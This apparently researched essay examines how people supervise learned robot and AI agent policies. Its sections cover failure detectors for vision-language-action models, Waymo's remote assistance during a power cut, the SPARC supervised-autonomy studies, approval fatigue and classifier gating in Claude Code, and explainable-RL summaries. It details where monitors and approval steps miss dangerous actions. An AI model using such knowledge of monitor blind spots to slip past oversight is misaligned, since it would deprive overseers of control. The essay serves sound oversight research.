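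Even if people think of the closest case, they may disagree about which one it is. For the robot with the parcel, the closest case by position is an ordinary delivery at the same point in the corridor, where the robot continues to the ward. The closest by weight is an overloaded tray, where the robot goes back to the pharmacy. A direct test would show people a robot in an unfamiliar state, ask what they expect it to do before it moves, and compare their answers with the predictions from several measures of distance.

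Users' expectations can also change quickly. Five of the 18 participants found a way to use the unaltered policy within their minute. They waited until the cup had almost reached the end of the flower bed before tipping it, so that the arm poured the beads while moving back. Strange behaviour can become predictable if it is consistent and the user has time to experiment, but a supervisor may see it only once.

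### When the imagined state leaves out a hazard

IODA replaces an unfamiliar state with the nearest familiar one before the policy chooses an action, so the policy does not receive whatever made the state unfamiliar. This is harmless when a cup tips over a flower bed. But if a child reaches into the arm's path, the nearest familiar state probably contains no child, and the arm will keep moving. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that autonomous cars could have similar problems, such as when one must drive on the pavement to avoid a more serious accident. A car that acted as if it were still on the road would ignore the pedestrians.

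Even in the flower task, IODA suppresses a response that the designers trained into the policy. If the cup held hot tea and somebody was sitting under it, a robot that reacted to the spill would be safer than one that continued smoothly.

A designer could limit the danger by replacing only the readings for what the user has deliberately changed, such as the wrist angle, and giving the policy the real readings for everything else. The robot would still need a separate collision check, since the policy may never have learned how to respond to a hand.

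Sally, the user, knows that the situation is unusual because she turned the wrist. A supervisor, such as a nurse watching from a doorway, may not know, and IODA would make the robot's behaviour look ordinary to her. A hospital robot using such a method should at least signal when it is acting on an imagined state.

### Detecting failure and stopping

A robot can instead stop or call for help when something seems wrong. Since 2025, much of the research on this has involved *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

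A robot that stopped at every unfamiliar task would often stop when it would have succeeded. But on some new tasks, stopping would be right every time. *OGAM* (2026) tested four policies on 24 feasible instructions that a program had generated to cover unusual combinations, and no policy completed any of them.

*SAFE* therefore detects failure instead of unfamiliarity. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns the policy's internal features into a failure score. These features are the numbers the policy computes between receiving an image and choosing a movement. The idea came from plots in which features from failing runs on different tasks fell in the same region.

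The detector then needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *SAFE* sets it with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the scores from successful runs. At each time $t$, the alarm sounds if

$$s_t > \mu_t+h_t$$

where $s_t$ is the failure score, $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that time, and $h_t$ is a margin. The method makes the margin wide enough that no more than a chosen share of successful runs, say 5%, should cause a false alarm. This holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it puts no limit on missed failures.

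A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails. In the following invented example of 1,000 runs, a high threshold catches 60% of failures and interrupts 5% of successful runs, while a low one catches 90% and interrupts 25%.

| Runs that fail | Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
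|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | High | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 2% | Low | 18 | 2 | 245 | 7% |
| 40% | High | 240 | 160 | 30 | 89% |
| 40% | Low | 360 | 40 | 150 | 71% |

Most of a reliable robot's alarms would be false at either threshold, so a nurse supervising it might stop responding to them before an unfamiliar situation makes them informative.

### How well do detectors work on new tasks?

*SAFE* measured how often a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, which would be 50% by guessing. In simulation, the better version of its own detector averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. Detectors that compared features by their distance from earlier runs tended to drop further on new tasks. One fell from 88% to 53% on one set of tasks, so it had mostly learned what particular tasks look like. *SAFE* also worked on a real arm with 13 tasks, three of them new to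 the detector. But in two of the examples shown, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

An alarm may come too late to help a supervisor. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a detection only if it came by the time the failure became apparent. They used Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, to estimate these times from video. They trained their own detector only on what happened before each failure, so that it would learn the warning signs.

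Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the new detector caught 68% of failures in time on familiar tasks in simulation, but 39% on tasks that required a new skill. On the same measure, a version of *SAFE* caught 63% and 30%. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, the new detector caught only 26% and *SAFE* 25%. Random alarms would catch about 20%, so neither detector would give a supervisor much warning there.

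The promised limit on false alarms can also fail on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee then holds only approximately, but argues that the thresholds transfer well because successful runs have similar scores on familiar and new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their experiment 14 times and found that a common way of setting the threshold kept false alarms within the limit on new tasks in at most 21% of repetitions. This is stronger evidence than similar scores, though their tests included larger changes of task and they were comparing this older method with their own.

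The approach limits both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits. It gave none in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions. In the others, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases, depending on how strict it was. A hospital would probably rather find out before installation that a robot's alarm can't meet the requirements than rely on one that only appears to meet them.

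*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic behaviour from confident pursuit of a wrong plan, which is harder to detect. A program can detect erratic behaviour by checking whether the policy's successive plans for the same few seconds disagree. A policy that has settled on the wrong plan stays consistent, so the paper adds a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress. The model also receives the elapsed time and the time limit, since a slow robot can look like one that has failed. A human supervisor would have trouble with the same cases, because a robot that moves purposefully towards the wrong cupboard is legible even though its plan is wrong.

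*VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two detectors finds a failure. Across six real-world tasks, each detector worked well on some, but only the combination worked well on nearly all of them.

An alarm is more useful if it tells the supervisor what is about to go wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp. On new tasks in simulation, its first guess was up to 79% better than always naming the most common type, but on the real robot it was only 8% better. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a policy that predicts video of what will happen along with its actions. Success depended far more on the accuracy of this video in scenes with unfamiliar lighting, clutter and table heights than in familiar ones. A supervisor could in principle compare the predicted video with what actually happens to see where the robot's predictions went wrong.

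### Showing what the robot cannot do

When a robot just stops, its supervisor has to work out why. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) proposes that the robot should instead make a movement that shows both what it is trying to do and why it can't. Earlier robots had moved back and forth in front of an obstacle or repeated the action that failed. Kwon and colleagues used a program to search for a movement that would look like an attempt at the particular task. People identified both the goal and the cause of the problem significantly better from these movements than from repeated failures.

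At a closed door, for example, the delivery robot could approach along the path it would take through the doorway, stop short and turn towards the handle. If it just kept bumping against the door, the nurse might think its navigation had failed. Exaggerated legible movement helps an observer identify a goal the robot can reach, but the movement at the door also has to show why the robot won't reach its goal.

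*ELEGNT* (2025) applied a similar idea to a lamp-like robot. When a user sent it to a place beyond its reach, one version displayed an error message. The other stretched as far as it could, looked back at the user and shook its head before answering in words.

Like the museum robot's requests for help, these movements work only for problems that the software can identify, such as a lamp's limited reach. A policy in an unfamiliar state may not provide a diagnosis, and an expressive movement based on a wrong diagnosis would mislead the supervisor more than a plain stop. The poor results for predicting failure types on a real robot suggest that wrong diagnoses would be common. Expressive movement is therefore better suited to known limits that users encounter repeatedly than to unanticipated situations.

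### When every robot asks at once

A robot that can't explain its problem can still ask a person for help, but it has to decide when to ask. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out that some methods for deciding this slow the robot down, while others need experts to label examples of failure, which uses up some of the expert time the robot was supposed to save. A larger difficulty arises when one event affects many robots.

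On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where every driver must stop, but the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

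SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the consequences more fully in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

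Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months later, reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. That can be enough when cars need help at different times. But if 1,500 cars each sent one question at the same moment, and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need almost 11 minutes to answer them all, and a car that moved on might have another question at the next junction. This calculation is only an illustration, because Waymo did not disclose its staffing during the power cut and some of the cars may have stalled for other reasons.

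The backlog was worse because some cars were blocking others. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, remote workers may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request independently. A worker would need to understand the situation on the whole street to know which car to help first.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed with fewer confirmations. That should help in the next power cut but may not in a different event that leaves a thousand cars uncertain at once. Fewer requests also mean that remote workers learn less, because they see a situation only when a car sends a request. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven companies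 answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but he said none disclosed how often its workers intervene.

A quick answer can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, which the US National Transportation Safety Board is still investigating. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and its stop arms out, then sent a prompt to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hit, but the request for help led to a violation after the car had stopped correctly.

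## Does approving each action keep the supervisor informed?

Under *supervised autonomy*, a person follows the whole session, unlike Waymo's remote workers, and can stop or replace any action before the robot carries it out. Researchers developed one such arrangement for therapy with autistic children, where the therapist supervises the robot and the child is its user.

In most earlier robot-enhanced therapy, a hidden operator chose everything the robot did. Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children*, objected that this ties up an extra person. They didn't want a fully autonomous robot either, because its policy would never be perfect and every action in therapy has to suit the treatment, the moment and the child's state. In their compromise, the therapist sets the goals, the robot works towards them, and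 the therapist can override each action before it happens.

Esteban and colleagues belonged to DREAM, a European project that began in 2014 and used a small humanoid robot called NAO. According to DREAM's *D6.3.4 Deliberative Subsystem* (2018), therapists assembled scripts from a list of actions. A script could also specify how the child should respond and how long to wait. The therapist's screen showed the next action, which ran automatically after a delay unless she started it sooner or picked another.

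The project's accounts differ on what happened when a child didn't follow the script. In the 2018 report, the robot handled the expected steps, but the therapist suggested the corrective action when something unexpected happened, such as a child losing interest. Software that would let the robot learn to suggest these actions was not yet part of the core system. *Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that pauses the script and looks for a way to re-engage the child, while the therapist can refuse its choice and substitute her own.

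Cao and colleagues report that children progressed about as well with the robot as in standard therapy. In an earlier phase, when people operated the robot remotely, children did as well or better at taking turns but worse at imitation. Neither result shows whether the therapists understood the robot. They could at least see the child for themselves, which was necessary because the system recognised only about 64% of facial expressions correctly in realistic conditions.

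### How the robot learns what to propose

DREAM's researchers developed SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), a method for robots to learn from therapists. At first, a teacher, who is also the robot's supervisor, selects every action, and the program stores each choice with the situation in which she made it. Once it has some examples, the program begins to propose actions, and she can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposed action after a short delay. The program learns from each response and counts silence as approval.

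In an early version, the screen displayed the name of an action, such as "positive feedback", and a three-second countdown, so the supervisor knew what the robot would do next without inferring it from movement. The display didn't show why the program had chosen that action or what would follow from it. She could see that praise was wrong just after a child's mistake, but she couldn't tell whether the program had misread the child's move or had learned to praise too often, which she would need to know to correct the robot permanently.

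*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compared SPARC with interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person rewards or penalises an action after the robot carries it out. Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. Some mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt. With interactive reinforcement learning, people used a slider to give rewards and could click on an object to draw the robot's attention to it. With SPARC, the robot looked at the object or place it was about to use, and people had two seconds to send it elsewhere.

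Each person taught the robot three times with each method. With SPARC, they taught it more of the recipe in less time, and the robot failed less often. Participants' very first session lasted a median of 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with interactive reinforcement learning. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, and half of all participants gave reasons related to control. One of the researchers also taught the robot as well as each method allowed. The robot never failed with SPARC, but it failed about three times per session with interactive reinforcement learning.

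The experiment probably exaggerates SPARC's advantage. Only 12.5% of the participants taught the whole recipe by interactive reinforcement learning, compared with 12 of 13 in the original test of that method. The original participants knew more about machine learning, and Senft and colleagues had to rebuild the software from a published description.

People who had control of the robot didn't always understand it. Some clicked on an object that the robot needed two actions to use, wrongly assuming that it could plan the first one itself. Others let the robot get stuck in a loop, such as moving left and then right. Each movement was harmless on its own, so a supervisor who approves one step at a time has to remember the previous steps to notice this sort of problem.

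Approving by silence also affects what the robot learns. In the cake experiment, an action that nobody stopped earned a reward of 0.25, and an action that the person chose instead earned 0.5. Leaving out one term of the formula, the program updated its estimate $Q$ of an action's value by

$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is how fast the program learns. Suppose that $\alpha=0.1$ and every action starts at zero. If a distracted teacher lets a wrong action through once, its value rises to 0.025. A single correction gives the right action 0.05, which puts it ahead. But if she misses the wrong action three times, its value reaches 0.068, and the robot will propose it again even after she has corrected it. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC reinforces actions that people let through by mistake, and that the teacher has to stay attentive throughout.

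### Three hours in a classroom

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) ran SPARC's main test with children in two primary schools in Plymouth, England (*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*). Seventy-five children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they had to feed ten animals to keep them alive, while a NAO robot sat opposite. The robot had 655 possible actions, such as moving an animal closer to its food, congratulating the child or repeating the rules.

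The children were in three groups of 25. In the first, the robot gave instructions at the start and then offered no help. In the second, a psychology PhD student taught and supervised the robot from a tablet using SPARC. In the third, the robot used what it had learned from her, and the software automatically accepted its own proposals after the delay.

The teacher didn't know how the learning algorithm worked or what the researchers expected to find, though she later became one of the paper's authors. Whenever she selected an action, she also marked the features of the game that mattered to her choice. The program compared new situations with old ones using only those features, which let it learn from few examples. The teaching took a little over three hours.

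The numbers of proposals the supervisor accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 children, although Senft and colleagues had expected her to accept more proposals as the robot improved. Her diary partly explains why. In the third session she wrote that she was cancelling everything "in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". By the thirteenth she had noticed that many proposals were good and that she was skipping them automatically. She never came to trust the robot completely, and near the end she still tended to refuse actions she considered valid.

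Proposals also came too quickly for the teacher to judge them all. In the paper's log of one minute with the 23rd child, the program made eight proposals. The teacher accepted two, replaced two and four times told the robot to wait. Once she refused a congratulation but had the robot congratulate the child a second and a half later, so she had presumably objected to the timing. A refusal in this log can therefore mean that the action was wrong, that it came too early or that the teacher had no time to assess it.

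She nevertheless reported that her workload fell. Senft and colleagues cite her behaviour as support, since she had begun typing notes on a laptop while glancing at the robot's interface. That suggests the job had become easier, but it also means she was no longer giving the robot her full attention.

The children learned about the same amount in all three groups. Judging by tests before and after the game, children with the passive robot gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing, compared with 11% for the supervised robot and 14% for the autonomous one. Children with either of the active robots did find more correct pairs of animal and food while playing. Senft and colleagues point out that they didn't compare the learned behaviour with hand-written rules or random actions, which might have done as well.

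### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

The autonomous robot used only actions that the teacher had already demonstrated. This helps a supervisor because she can list everything the robot might do and rule out anything worse. The hospital could likewise limit its delivery robot to driving, waiting and returning to the pharmacy.

But the guarantee doesn't cover the situations in which the robot performs its actions. The children in Plymouth did things nobody had planned for, such as deliberately waiting or playing frantically. Like IODA, the program relied on the closest familiar case, however poor the match. Suppose a child stops playing because he is upset. If the game looks as it did when the teacher congratulated another child, the robot may congratulate him. If the right response is to fetch an adult and the teacher never demonstrated that, the robot can't propose it.

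The teacher had been dealing with such cases herself. She was still refusing about as many proposals at the end as at the beginning, so the autonomous robot was acting without checks that she had still been making. It timed its actions much as the supervised robot had, but performed several kinds of action at clearly different rates. Anyone who got to know the robot during the supervised sessions had seen behaviour that the teacher helped shape, and might have formed the wrong expectations of how the robot would act alone.

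### When nobody objects

SPARC treats silence as consent because the supervisor could have objected. That is reasonable only if she was paying attention, had time to decide and knew what a good action would be. SPARC's first experiment provides some evidence on the last condition. In *SPARC* (2015), Senft, Baxter and colleagues asked ten members of a robotics research group to supervise a robot that was helping a "child", played by a second robot, to sort pictures by emotion. The supervised robot learned from their choices in one session and proposed one of four actions at random in the other. The order of the sessions varied between participants.

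| Robot | Proposals replaced in a supervisor's first session | Proposals replaced in a supervisor's second session |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 31% | 46% |
| Random | 50% | 68% |

Senft and colleagues emphasise the difference between the rows, which shows that people achieved similar results with fewer interventions when the robot learned. The difference between the columns matters more for supervision. New supervisors let through half of the random robot's proposals, while people who had already supervised the learning robot let through about a third. The new supervisors also thought the random robot made fewer errors, rating it 2.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0. The exact figures mean little with so few participants, and more than one of the four actions may have been acceptable at any moment. But the robot was equally random for both groups, so the new supervisors probably let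 more proposals through because they did not yet know what to object to. Experienced supervisors may not know either in an unanticipated situation.

Keeping the supervisor's attention is a separate problem. Senft and colleagues expected SPARC to reduce how often therapists had to intervene, but not how closely they had to watch. As the proposals improve, a therapist spends longer watching without having to intervene, but still has to react within seconds when she does need to step in. Sarter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of experienced airline pilots, who had a similar job, and found that they often missed mode changes on a display in front of them.

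One remedy would be for the delivery robot to wait until the nurse answers. It would then never act on a proposal she hadn't noticed, but medicines could sit in the corridor while she was busy with a patient. She would also have to answer every proposal, including the hundreds that are obviously fine. Software developers have already tried this arrangement on a large scale.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

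Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared, the agent by default asked its users, who are also its supervisors, to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran. Unlike SPARC's robot, it did nothing until they answered. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

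Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure alone shows that users are inattentive, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful.

Testing whether people are attentive requires giving them commands they should refuse. Anthropic did this, and Hyrax, a software vendor, summarises the results. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that decides whether each command is safe to run blocked 89% of the same commands.

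Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, because it was making the classifier the default for most of its subscribers. The drop during a session may also have causes other than fatigue, such as harder tasks in the longer sessions. Fatigue can't explain why the figure was only 17% at the start. People may not have recognised the commands as dangerous, much as new supervisors didn't recognise the random robot's poor proposals.

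At these rates, a person's approval hardly changes the chance that a command will do harm, though it still records who authorised the command. If one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 98% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, then 0.88% of approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. At the rate for long sessions, the figure is 0.97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, from which Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible, since a plan, unlike a single command, shows how the steps fit together. But a plan also gives people more to object to. If each plan had 16 steps, and users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans without reading any more carefully. Users may also reject a plan just because they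 want to adjust it. Planting a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, would help to settle whether users read plans more carefully.

### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience, many stop approving each action. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage data on the site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, while those with at least 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

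Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the move to automatic approval as steadily growing trust, but adds that some people may be changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from early on, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person changes.

The two trends are compatible. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent run but stepping in more often when something seems unusual. That would be a sensible use of attention, and interruptions are better evidence of attention than a 97% approval rate, because people have to notice something before they interrupt. But users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command, so they have to interrupt it instead.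 Part of the rise in interruptions could therefore be objections that users would previously have made by refusing. The figures also don't show how many interruptions were justified or how many problems people missed.

Interrupting an agent becomes harder as its turns, the stretches in which it works without returning to the user, get longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which most people can follow. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person who looks up after half an hour and sees an odd command hasn't seen the steps that led to it.

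When the classifier decides which commands to allow, users see fewer routine requests. If it blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. She then has to decide at a difficult moment, about work she may not have been following. The classifier may well prevent more harm than she would, but she learns little from it about what the agent is doing.

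Some people decide in advance which work they want to review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself. Anthropic chose this customer's story, so he may not be typical, but his rule is reasonable. The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues similarly looked more closely at important tasks. The rule focuses his attention on work he already knows is sensitive, so it won't help when a session he expected to be routine goes wrong while he is looking at another one.

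## Do explanations help people predict behaviour in new situations?

Supervisors need some idea beforehand of where an agent is likely to go wrong so that they know which robot or session to watch. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to provide this by explaining a learned policy to people. They have distilled policies into decision trees or programs, shown people selected clips of an agent at work, described its habits in words, and built software that answers questions such as "why not the other action?"

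No explanation can cover everything a policy might do. A nurse who has learned how the delivery robot handles blocked corridors still has to work out what it will do with a visitor's parcel. An experiment is therefore relevant to her problem only if participants had to predict behaviour in situations the explanation did not cover.

### Choosing which moments to show

The simplest way to get to know an agent is to watch it, but most of what it does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car on an empty motorway, which tells a viewer little about how the car reacts when another one cuts in. Their program runs the agent in simulation and keeps the moments when its choice of action matters most. It scores the importance of each state $s$ as

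$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own Q-value for action $a$, its estimate of the total reward to come. A large gap between the best and worst actions means that a mistake would be expensive. The program fills a list with states and, once the list is full, replaces the lowest-scoring one whenever it meets a state with a higher score. Because a single moment is hard to interpret, the viewer sees a short clip that includes the steps before and after it. In the experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 steps each.

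Suppose the delivery robot can continue to the ward, wait, or return to the pharmacy, and the summary has room for two clips. The values here are invented.

| State | Continue | Wait | Return | Gap | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | Continues |
| Person steps in front of it | −40 | 8 | 5 | 48 | Waits |
| Lift doors are closing | −15 | 7 | 4 | 22 | Waits |
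| Visitor's parcel on the tray | 6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 | Returns |

The program selects the clips of the person and the lift doors. The robot waits in both, so a nurse who has seen them could reasonably expect it to wait whenever something unusual happens. With a parcel on its tray, it turns back instead. The program ranks that state last because the robot's estimates for the three actions are almost equal. A small gap between estimates may mean that the choice doesn't matter, but it may also mean that the policy never learned what matters in that state. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states people would consider important.

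This example favours the method because it assumes a parcel appeared in the simulation. If none did, no scoring rule could select one.

The score also depends on actions the robot would never take. If the robot had a fourth action, driving into the wall, worth −50 in every state, the gaps would be 60, 58, 57 and 56.2. The empty corridor would move from third place to first. Amir and Amir list this as a weakness of their measure when an agent has many possible actions.

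A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids filling the summary with similar clips. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. If the program treated the person and the lift doors as similar, the parcel could keep the second place, provided it appeared before the summary was full and nothing more important resembled it.

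Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people recruited online, 40 in one experiment and 48 in another. Participants watched clips of two Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose one to play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled some people, who saw the best agent take more risks early on and concluded that it would soon lose. In the second experiment, the more varied summaries helped people tell apart the two agents that were closest in ability. A hospital choosing between robots faces a similar decision, but participants never had to predict what an agent would do, even in a familiar state.

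Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the highest-scoring states and still differ greatly in overall ability. It proposes summarising the disagreements between two policies. That would suit the experienced nurse whose hospital has replaced the old robot, since she needs to see where the new one acts differently.

### How people fill in what they haven't seen

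Sheidlower and colleagues designed a robot arm to act in an unfamiliar state as it would in the nearest familiar one, and assumed that people would expect this. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that people do not always predict an agent's behaviour in the same way. A person may expect the agent to do what it did in similar states, which corresponds to imitation learning, or may work out what the agent is trying to achieve and expect it to act accordingly, which corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning.

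In simulations, Lage and colleagues found that reconstructions of a policy were worse when the summary had been chosen for a different kind of reasoning than the one used to reconstruct it. In their experiment with people, participants reasoned differently in different contexts, and matching the summary to their reasoning could improve their performance. Reconstructing a policy means filling in states that the summary omits, so it is closer to the nurse's problem than choosing between two Pac-Man players is, although the omitted states can still be routine for the agent.

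The two kinds of reasoning can also fail together. After seeing the two clips, a nurse who predicts by copying them would expect the robot to wait when it has a parcel. A nurse who concludes that its goal is to deliver medicines safely would expect it to continue to the ward, and neither nurse would expect it to turn back.

A written summary leaves less for people to work out. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, turned 50 recorded runs of each agent into text and had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, describe the patterns. The model wrote ten summaries, and a program picked one that was neither too general nor too specific. According to the summary of an agent that crosses a room full of moving obstacles, the agent became inconsistent when obstacles were close together. It completed all 500 test runs, so its success rate would not have revealed this inconsistency.

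A sentence like that could help a supervisor know when to pay attention. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and were at least as good at identifying agents from them. But identifying an agent from a description doesn't require predicting its behaviour in a new situation, and 50 runs without a parcel give the language model no information about parcels to include in a summary.

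### Deciding when to take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, tested how summaries of an agent's behaviour affect a supervisor's decision about when to take control. They argue that a supervisor may not have time to read an explanation of each state and decide whether to intervene, so she should learn about the agent's policy in advance.

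Their method scores a whole summary instead of individual moments. A program learns to imitate the agent using only the clips in the summary $S$, and then predicts the agent's actions in a separate set of recorded situations, $\tilde D$. The score is

$$\text{Score}(S)=\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde D}\log P_S(a\mid s)$$

where $P_S(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the action the agent really took. An imitator that always gave the right action a probability of 0.8 would score −0.22, while one that gave it 0.3 would score −1.20. The best summary is the one that lets the imitator predict most accurately what the clips don't show, so the method has a test of transfer built in. But the recorded situations come from the agent's ordinary driving, and the score can't reward clips for preparing anyone for events that never occurred there.

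Menkes and colleagues made a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway, but in the leftmost lane followed a crude policy that only accelerated or only braked. They showed 160 people either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary of five episodes. In each of ten questions, participants then chose which of two paused scenes they would take control in. Only the five questions with a correct answer counted towards the result. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

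The comparison shows that the choice of clips matters, but not how much a summary helps, because every participant saw one. Menkes and colleagues do not report whether the summaries lacked scenes like those in the test. A good summary would probably have included some left-lane driving, in which case participants were recognising a fault they had already seen. Each question also required them to take over in one of the two scenes, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would interrupt a car that was driving well.

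In an earlier pilot, people who saw collisions in a summary tended to associate the agent with other scenes of collisions, regardless of how fast it drove or how it changed lanes. A nurse who had seen a clip of the delivery robot hitting a trolley might similarly watch for collisions and pay less attention to a wrong turn.

### Putting a policy into words

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents software that describes a robot's policy and answers people's questions about it. The software works with both hand-written logic and learned policies.

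To answer "when do you return to the pharmacy?", such a program collects the states in which the robot returns and those in which it does something else. It describes each state by yes-or-no features that somebody has chosen, finds the shortest logical condition that separates the two groups, and inserts it into a sentence template. Suppose the robot returned twice with an overweight tray and continued twice with a normal one, and a person was nearby once with each kind of tray. The person's presence made no difference, so the program drops that feature and answers, "I return when the tray is too heavy."

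To answer "why didn't you return?", the program compares that state with those in which the robot did return, and lists the conditions that were missing. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) uses charts to answer such questions. It compares them with Hayes and Shah's written answers for a simulated taxi, a box-stacking robot and an agent that recommends HIV drugs. It reports that the charts improved trust and understanding more than the written answers did among people who were not experts in reinforcement learning.

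Unlike a clip, a rule in words explicitly covers cases that nobody has seen. The nurse can use the rule "I return when the tray is too heavy" to predict what the robot will do with a heavy parcel. But the rule may mention the wrong feature. If every heavy load in the records was also tall enough to block the camera, the robot may have turned back because of the blocked camera, and the program could not tell which was the cause. In that case, the robot would also turn back with a light but tall parcel, which the rule does not predict.

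Learned policies are prone to this problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained in mazes to pursue objects with a particular colour and shape. It notes that agents can behave very differently outside their training environments while sometimes still pursuing a goal coherently. If the colour and shape always appeared together in training, a description that mentioned only one of them could fit every recorded run, but it would fail once the agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape.

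### Explaining a team of agents

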